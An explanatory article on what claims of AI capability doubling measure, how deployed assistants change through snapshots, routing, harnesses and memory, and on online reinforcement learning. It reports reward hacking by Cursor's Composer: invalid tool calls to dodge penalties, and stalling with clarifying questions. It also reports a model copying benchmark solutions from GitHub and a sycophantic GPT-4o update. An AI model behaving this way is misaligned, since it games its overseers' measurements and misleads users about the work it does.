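# Do deployed AI models improve between releases, and what do "doubling every six months" claims measure?

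## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to respond to users. People commonly claim that these assistants get steadily better and that their capability doubles about every six months, much as the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling under Moore's law. The doubling figures come mostly from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can finish on its own with a 50% chance of success. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

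The "steadily better" claim has a well-known slogan: "This is the worst AI you will ever use". In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) repeats it from an earlier book and adds that it has been literally true at every moment since.

Some versions of the doubling claim are worded more strictly than others. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) says language models' "abilities" double every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI is "getting twice as good" at the same pace. A blog post, *MyNotes:Doubling Growth #ai* (2026), repeats an extreme version from another article, which says the best models will be "250 times more capable" than today's by the 2028 US election. That number is about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256) at four months each.

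*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. This version of the claim names a quantity and the kinds of work it covers, whereas looser versions refer only to "abilities". METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) are careful to limit their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, to skills that matter for AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, warns that METR's famous chart covers only programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

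### What produces an answer

An AI assistant is built around a model, which consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the developer normally freezes them afterwards, so conversations with users don't change them. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model's weights. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to put the date in the name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.

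Shorter names are sometimes aliases, which the provider can point at a different snapshot without the user changing anything. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* told developers that aliases would move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and recommended the full dated names for anything that needs consistent behaviour. Aliases are hard to recognise by sight. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies a single fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains. OpenAI's chat-latest is meant to move, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots behind that name on August 6, October 7 and November 24.

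The weights alone cannot do the budget. The deployed system is everything that produces the answer: the weights, the developer's standing instructions, tools such as a calculator, any memory of earlier chats, the routing software that picks a model for each question, and the software that serves the reply. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it through many steps. With the receipts, the harness might have the model open each photograph, note the amounts, add them with the calculator, and recheck them if the total looks wrong.

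All of this can change while the weights stay the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The models kept the same names but may well have read receipts better the next day. Anthropic also acknowledges that updates to its request router, safety filters or sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next piece of text) occasionally change behaviour slightly even when the weights stay the same.

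Judging whether an assistant has improved also requires distinguishing its capability, which is what it can do when someone sets it up well, from its behaviour, which is what it does on a given prompt. If the budget assistant starts rounding every amount to the nearest dollar but gives its old answers when asked for exact cents, its behaviour has changed but its capability has not.

People, including researchers, easily confuse a model's behaviour with its capability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) re-examined a widely shared paper in which the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The June snapshot did far worse, but all 500 numbers were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite".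 In most cases, neither snapshot checked for divisors. The model's behaviour had changed between snapshots, but neither snapshot had the capability to identify primes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected capability to stay largely constant between snapshots, because in 2023 capability came from pre-training, the expensive first phase that developers do not repeat. There is less reason to expect this now, because reasoning models gain a good deal of their skill in later training. These models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering.

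### Four meanings of "AI improves"

Whether AI has got better at the receipts since last spring depends on which AI is meant, and there are at least four possibilities.

For one fixed snapshot the answer is no, apart from repairs to the software around it. The weights are the same numbers they were.

A single named product may or may not improve between releases. OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 without changing its name. An update like that can make a model better at handling receipts and worse at something else, and only repeated measurement under the same name can show which effects it had.

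A single firm's best model improves in steps, when the firm releases a new one, and releases now come more than once a year. OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Some users may not get the new model at release. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it left out people on the free plan, so their assistant did not improve that day.

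The frontier is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date, so it can never go down. This makes "the worst AI you will ever use" close to true by definition for someone who always switches to the best model available, but it doesn't show whether the assistant on a particular phone has improved since last month. The doubling claims are also about the frontier. They compare the leading models at different dates, so someone who stays with one snapshot should not expect that doubling.

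### How to calculate a doubling time

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is the stretch in which it becomes twice as large. Take a first measurement h₁ and a second measurement h₂, with a time Δt between them. In that time the quantity goes through Δt/T doublings, so h₂/h₁ = 2^(Δt/T). Taking logarithms and solving for T gives:

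T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

If the best models could handle one-hour tasks in one January and five-hour tasks the next, the doubling time is T = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. If the second measurement were four hours instead, T would be 6 months; at seven hours, it would be 4.3 months. An estimate from two points is therefore unreliable. Two points also cannot show that the growth is exponential, since the formula gives a doubling time for any two rising values. Showing that requires measurements of many models over several years that fall near a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount.

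To turn a doubling time in months into growth per year, compute 2^(12/T):

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | about 330 times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 1,000 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Shortening it from 7 months to 3.5, for example, raises growth from 3.3 times a year to 10.8, which a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, rounds to ten. Two people could both accept "every six months or so", one with seven months in mind and the other with 3.6, and their forecasts for three years from now would differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

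### Why doubling needs a true zero

The formula contains a ratio, h₂/h₁, and ratios make sense only on a scale where zero means none of the thing being measured, as it does for money and length but not for temperature in Celsius. When a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the reading doubles, but the room isn't twice as hot. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68 degrees, a rise of 36%.

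Task length in hours passes this test. An eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour task, whether measured in hours or minutes.

A percentage score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) cannot show that a model's ability has doubled. A model that scores zero on a hard mathematics test may still be able to do arithmetic. A model that scores 60% cannot double its score, however much it improves. If each question offers five options, random guessing earns about 20%. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, adds that a typical benchmark is a loose mix of tasks. The designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, so a ten-point gain early on may reflect very different progress from a ten-point gain later.

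The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around the limits of any one test by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. However, its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, the frontier rises from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an apparent gain of 29%. If Epoch AI had subtracted 120 from every score, the index would fit the data equally well, but the frontier score would appear to have grown almost sevenfold. A doubling time for the ECI would therefore depend on where Epoch AI put the zero.

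### Does capability have a scale at all?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Lewis argues that measuring in hours is not enough to support the popular claim. According to the essay, no available measure puts capability itself on the y-axis, the vertical axis of a progress chart.

The argument assumes that a test result reflects what the test measures, and that what the test measures reflects what people care about. Both relationships can be loose if the test is only used for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody concludes that they are 50% better. Claims about how much better someone or something is require both relationships to be extremely close, and they almost never are. Running speed, for example, has a meaningful zero and consistent units, and faster footballers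 are better players, all else equal, but doubling a player's speed does not double their footballing ability.

Lewis then examines each measure of AI. The ECI uses an assumed curve to convert benchmark scores into distances between models, but other curves fit the data about equally well. In an earlier version of the index, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about half the size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although most people have the impression that the first jump was larger.

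Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. Lewis found that the length of task a model can handle on METR's tests doubles with roughly every six percentage points added to the share of tasks it solves, so steady gains in that share appear as exponential growth in task length. Similarly, Epoch AI noted at the ECI's launch that a 5-point gain on the index went with about one doubling of METR's task length. These results don't settle whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially. Lewis suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A child may take minutes over a sum that an adult does in a second, but few would say that the adult is hundreds of times more able.

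If capability were proportional to task length and doubled every six months, its level seven months ago would be 45% of today's. The most awkward consequence is that, on any date, the previous seven months would account for more progress than all of computing before them. Lewis also gives actual task lengths of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. By the same measure, that single release would be a bigger advance than all progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

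This objection is strong against "AI is twice as capable" but much weaker against "AI can finish tasks twice as long", whose truth doesn't depend on what capability turns out to be. Lewis concedes that the choice between the two shapes is partly a matter of taste, and that time might be the right measure after all. One reader who replied to the essay said that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it.

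The argument for measuring in hours is that people know what an hour of work is. Vaintrob criticizes benchmark scores but is "more relaxed" about METR's measure because it estimates a quantity that exists outside the test. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, call this anchoring in an external scale the key idea of METR's chart. The ECI has no such anchor, which lets Epoch combine many benchmarks in one index but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

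Measuring tasks by length, however, does not guarantee that equal increases in length are equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for the systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in hours, has grown exponentially.

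## What stays fixed and what changes in a deployed assistant

Progress charts compare models, but people use those models as part of larger systems. When someone gives ChatGPT photographs of last month's receipts and asks how much they spent on travel, several other programs handle the message before and after the model runs.

### From the message to the answer

In ChatGPT, which model answers depends mostly on the user's plan and menu selection. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. It is less clear which model free users get. The same page, from late November 2026, lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them, but OpenAI had promised them GPT-6 Luna in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for October 7.

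OpenAI has repeatedly changed how much of this choice is automatic. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router that sent some questions to a quick model and others to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI soon added manual settings, and The Decoder reported that users could hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had answered. With GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' questions to the reasoning model, according to a release note reproduced by devicebase, a product-information site. Plus and Pro subscribers now set the thinking level themselves, although OpenAI says ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

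Usage limits can also move a conversation to another model. Someone on the $200 plan who uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro allowance gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium setting instead. In mid-2026, OpenAI also let workplace administrators redirect automatically routed reasoning requests to a smaller model, so an employee's answers could change because an administrator changed a setting.

Next, the software puts OpenAI's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. The model processes both as one text, so new instructions take effect with the next message and require no training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record one such change on January 22, 2026, intended to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, but do not give the new wording. Users can adjust the tone further in their settings.

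The software may then add stored information about the user, such as that they count train tickets as travel but parking as a car expense. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it mostly stored facts that people explicitly asked it to remember. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes its own notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which also revises old notes as time passes, so that a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record that the user went. This layer can therefore change between any two conversations, and the user can also change it by editing a summary of the notes.

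Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's internal test results. Between the 2025 and 2026 memory systems, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy on questions where time had passed rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same model with both systems, so newer weights may explain part of the gain. Users can see some of the remembered material used in an answer, but the list may be incomplete, according to a release note copied by devicebase.

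The model can also call tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. For the receipts, the model might write a short program to add up the amounts. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists web search, file search, a code interpreter and control of a computer among the model's supported tools. The software adds retrieved documents in the same way, so an answer can change because someone edited a web page or a shared file. OpenAI changes the tools often and announces many of the changes. On October 16, 2026, for example, it improved GPT-6 Pro's use of tools and let the model run several agents in parallel, without changing the model's name.

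The system also sets how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts the default, using experiments that weigh answer quality against speed. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. For those 25 days, people who chose Extended to get more reasoning got less than they had asked for, though the model's name had not changed. Since August 2026, OpenAI has given Plus and Pro users a slider for reasoning time. Developers can set GPT-6 Astra's effort to any of five levels, and Anthropic gives its current Claude models different default levels.

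The serving software beneath all this turns the photographs into numbers, runs the weights on the provider's chips and selects each next piece of text. The image bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026 was in this software. OpenAI told developers about the fix and advised them to rerun their tests. Smaller changes may come without notice. Anthropic tells developers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Safety checks also run alongside the model. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors supported agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review, so a change to the monitor could interrupt a task that the same weights would have finished the week before.

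### Why the weights do not learn from the conversation

To produce a reply, the computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate which pieces of text are likely to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process does not change the weights. Training is a separate procedure in which the developer's software compares the model's output with a target or scores it, calculates how changing each weight would improve the result, and adjusts the weights slightly.

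Developers have practical reasons not to update a deployed model's weights directly from users' conversations. A very large number of people use the same weights, so one person's mistaken or malicious correction could affect everyone else. Each update would also produce a slightly different model, which the developer would have to test again.

If the user writes that parking counts as travel after all, the assistant can apply the correction for the rest of the chat because the sentence remains in the text it is working from. A new chat starts without that sentence unless the memory system has saved it. The correction changes the text the model works from and leaves the model itself unchanged, though to the user this can look like learning. A saved correction affects only that user, and deleting it removes its effect.

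A company may also save the conversation and use it for training later. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their content used to improve OpenAI's models, through a setting separate from memory. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party profile of that model, OpenAI does not train on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer opts in, though it keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse.

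If the conversation about receipts does enter a training set, the developer would typically filter it, mix it with a great deal of other data, train a new version and test that version before release. The model that took part in the conversation does not change. Any effect appears later, in a different snapshot and for all of that snapshot's users, and the new model may not have learned this person's view of parking. Some companies do update weights repeatedly from live use, but assistants do not work this way by default.

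### What the providers promise about versions

Developers access models through an application programming interface (API), and their software specifies a model by name. Providers differ in how firmly they tie that name to one set of weights.

| Name | What the provider says about it |
|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | A fixed snapshot; Anthropic does not update its weights or configuration |
| gpt-6-astra | OpenAI lists it under "snapshots and aliases", with no dated version |
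| chat-latest | An alias that OpenAI updates regularly to follow ChatGPT |
| gemini-3.5-flash | A stable model, a type that Google says usually doesn't change |
| gemini-flash-latest | An alias that Google moves with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email |

Anthropic's promise is the clearest, though it doesn't cover the serving software. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists GPT-6 Astra only under an undated name, so a developer can't tell from the list whether OpenAI might later point that name at different weights. Other undated OpenAI names are aliases. For example, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI acknowledges that chat-latest is unstable, and its *Chat Latest* recommends a different model for software that customers depend on.

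Google's "usually" allows for exceptions even in its stable models. Its aliases can change much more. On May 19, 2026, Google switched gemini-flash-latest to the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). That alias can point to stable, preview or experimental models. Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers, has a version that moves only to the latest stable model.

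A developer who requests a fixed snapshot, writes the system prompt, picks the tools and sets the reasoning effort controls most of the layers that affect an answer. Someone using the ChatGPT app controls far fewer. They can keep GPT-5.6 Sol by selecting it by name, but OpenAI moved people who had chosen "Latest" from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 as it rolled out the new model. A model selected by name can also change. OpenAI altered GPT-5.2 Instant twice in less than three weeks in early 2026. It identified the January change as a new system prompt, but described the February 10 change only as an improvement in "response style and quality", which could mean new instructions, new weights or both.

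### How a system can gain capability with the same weights

The budget example shows why changes outside the weights can matter. GPT-6 Astra's training data stops at the end of April 2026, so it can't work out a November exchange rate by reasoning, but it can find one with a web search. A model that sometimes slips when adding forty amounts can write a program that adds them correctly. A harness that has the model recheck its total can catch other mistakes. More time to reason also helps, because the model can write out intermediate steps and use them in later ones. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, which used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category OpenAI tested.

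Those reviews do not give the size of the effect. The most direct evidence of its size comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The simplest harness let the model alternate between thinking and using tools. Another had it write a full plan first. The most elaborate gave the same model separate roles for planning the task, carrying it out and reviewing progress. Starace registered predictions in advance and planned three attempts at each question.

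On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst, if crashed attempts counted as wrong. The gap grew to 28 points when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect, which had mainly hit the two harnesses with a planning step. The 28-point figure is less reliable because it compares the harnesses on somewhat different sets of attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17-point gap is more reliable because the defect did not affect it. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points, and chance alone will produce a small gap because the difference between best and worst can never be negative.

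The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of the tools, although both lie outside the weights. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have left more for a planning harness to contribute. No one design was always better. On the easier questions, Opus 4.7 did best with the simplest harness.

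A larger programming test, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller differences. Three models attempted 642 coding tasks in each of three harnesses. One harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two added dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left less room for improvement than Inkling, the weakest of the three, had. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in one harness and 32 in another.

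The harness also affected how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a model used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A provider that switched from the second harness to the first could halve the computing used for each answer while accuracy stayed about the same.

It is still unclear whether harnesses matter less as models improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suggests that they do, as do published coding scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. That 20-point range is nearly as large as the gain from replacing the model with Claude Opus 4 in the same harness, which raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 together, the range across harnesses is only about 4 points. But Starace predicted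 smaller gaps for stronger models and did not find them. Excluding defective attempts, Opus 4.7 gained more from the planning harnesses on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did. One explanation that fits both results is that harnesses matter most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do, and many coding tests are now well within the strongest models' ability.

A simpler harness can outperform a more elaborate one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. It also lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from a public harness to one built by its developer, xAI. Such comparisons do not show which part of the harness made the difference, because separate teams built the harnesses with very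 different amounts of effort.

The effect also varies with the kind of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A new harness can also change which tasks a system solves without raising its total score, so one user might notice a clear improvement on the same day another user's assistant gets worse.

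Finally, a tool can raise a score without making the system better at the work. When Dan and colleagues checked an earlier version of their benchmark, they found that one leading model with internet access had copied the official solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

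## Systems whose weights are updated from live use

A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, but Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used online reinforcement learning to update its own models several times a day based on programmers' reactions to them. Reinforcement learning gives a model's actions numerical scores, called rewards, and changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In the online version, the scores come from live users, who soon receive the updated model.

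### Cursor's code completion

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next. When the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor learns which suggestions people accept and reject without asking for ratings.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn this into a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is:

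0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average of -0.15, so the model does best by showing the first and withholding the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

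Cursor applies the reward using a policy gradient method. For each suggestion, the training software calculates which small changes to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, then multiplies those changes by the reward. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions that came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to give users the new version and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers gave users a new model only every few months.

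The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That makes the editor less distracting, but it isn't evidence that the model became better at writing code.

### Cursor's coding agent

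By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights. Cursor checks the new version for unexpected regressions with a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if none are significant.

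In an A/B test comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest, and Cursor does not say how many five-hour cycles they took.

Cursor also trains in simulated coding environments. Training only there would avoid experimenting on customers, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Training on real users removes that source of error, but it does not prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so received no negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid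 requests as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. This was harder to recognise as a problem because it looked like good behaviour. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling sharply and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done. That holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it did not.

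Live training also cannot turn a bad model into a good one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano calls this a paradox, because the model must already be good enough for people to use before it can learn from them. He also describes the method as inefficient. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real user provides only one attempt and has to deal with the result if it goes badly.

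Most of Composer's skill therefore comes from conventional training. Cursor is the company best known for live updates, but its large improvements still come with named releases. To make Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code and then in simulated environments. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same base, and attributes the improvement to larger-scale training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

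### Other products that learn from clicks

Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, uses a language model to suggest searches on its homepage. *AIGQ* (2026) describes updating the model daily by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how often people click. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate.

*InitGen* (2026) describes a model that writes the conversation starters an assistant suggests. Its developers first trained it on user feedback, then added daily updates, and click-through rose by a further 20.1%. They tested each change in a separate period, so part of that increase could reflect differences between the periods. The training method learns from examples marked as wanted or unwanted, so it is closely related to online reinforcement learning but not a strict case of it.

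These systems, like Cursor Tab, do one narrow job and get clear feedback from users within seconds. The daily updates also help the systems keep up with users' changing interests, which matters more for shopping searches than for arithmetic on receipts.

### Why general assistants mostly do not work this way

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models that keep learning, identifies the central obstacle as catastrophic forgetting, in which an update that improves one task disturbs what the model needs for earlier ones and performance on those drops sharply. One study it reviews fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters (weights) on a series of tasks. Knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined, and the larger models declined more. Another study found that part of the loss was recoverable. Cursor can tolerate more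 forgetting than OpenAI could, because a general-purpose assistant has more skills to lose. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor cares about only one task, software engineering inside its own product.

Forgetting can affect safety too. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which training in sequence weakened models' safety behaviour as well as their general ability. A safety assessment applies to the snapshot the developer tested. A new version every five hours would mean more than thirty a week. Automated tests can be run on each one, but experts who spend days or weeks looking for dangerous behaviour cannot examine them all.

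The reward is also harder to define. Whether a programmer keeps an edit depends at least partly on whether the code works. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal deadline may not know whether the answer is right, and may reward the reply that sounds most confident or agreeable. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users.

Users could exploit such a reward deliberately. A company that wanted an assistant to recommend its product could run thousands of accounts that approve of any answer naming the product. Even honest feedback is lopsided. *InitGen* reports that highly active users supplied a large proportion of it, and that click-through rose 5.7% after adjusting for activity.

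Training on live conversations also creates a privacy risk. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so one customer's private details could appear in another's answer. Deleting a conversation after training does not undo its effect on the weights. A developer who trains every few hours also has much less time to filter out private details than one who trains every few months.

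Despite these problems, a provider could update a model from live use by limiting updates to small changes in style, or by updating a separate copy of the model for each customer.

### Research on learning without forgetting

One way to reduce forgetting is to train a model on its own answers instead of making it imitate someone else's. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model as its own teacher. Suppose the new skill is answering chemistry questions, and the developers have a worked example for each question:

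1. The model, acting as the student, sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. A second copy, acting as the teacher, sees the question and the worked example. For each position in the student's answer, the software calculates how likely the teacher would have been to write each possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
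4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats with new questions.

The teacher sees a worked example along with the question, and the student gradually learns to do what the teacher can do without seeing the example itself. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities for possible answers, π(·|x), and the teacher's, π(·|x, c), where x is the question and c is the worked example. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

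The method causes less forgetting because the teacher is still nearly the same as the original model. On a tool-use task, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned to copy the worked examples directly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three skills separately and tested it on six benchmarks of older skills. It had averaged 65.5% on those benchmarks before the training.

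| New skill | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older skills after ordinary fine-tuning | Older skills after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

The model learned the science skill slightly better with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on older skills fell by one point instead of twelve. It also learned all three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. But self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model. It also needs expert examples, which ordinary conversations rarely supply. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

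A closely related method has done much worse over a longer sequence. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher is given feedback or solutions. They trained a model on maths, then science, tool use and coding. Its maths score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but was back at 34.4% by the end, and its tool-use score fell from 48.9% at the start to 9.9% at the end. When the teacher was updated more quickly to match the student, scores collapsed to near zero. This is probably because self-distillation corrects every token, so it reinforces the teacher's errors and verbal habits along with its skill.

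Wang and colleagues got better retention from GRPO, an established reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts a problem several times and the attempts that beat the group's average are reinforced. The GRPO-trained model learned maths less well at first (44.7%) but ended above the original model in every category. GRPO is poorly suited to live use because it relies on repeated attempts at the same problem, which a real user does not provide.

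Researchers are also testing methods closer to deployment. *CLaaS* (2026) updates a deployed model's weights from feedback and mixes in stored earlier experiences to limit forgetting. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model improved on a fixed test after each of two rounds of training on user feedback. However, the users in the second round were simulated, and two rounds are too few to show the effect of a year of daily updates.

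### Is learning on the job necessary?

Stored memory carries information from one session to the next without changing the weights, but a system can keep information and still not learn from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that many tests measure how well a system answers questions about a history it was given, which cannot show whether it gained a new ability. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes on a new supplier's receipts, after corrections on other suppliers', has learned something more general than a remembered fact, such as that parking is a car expense.

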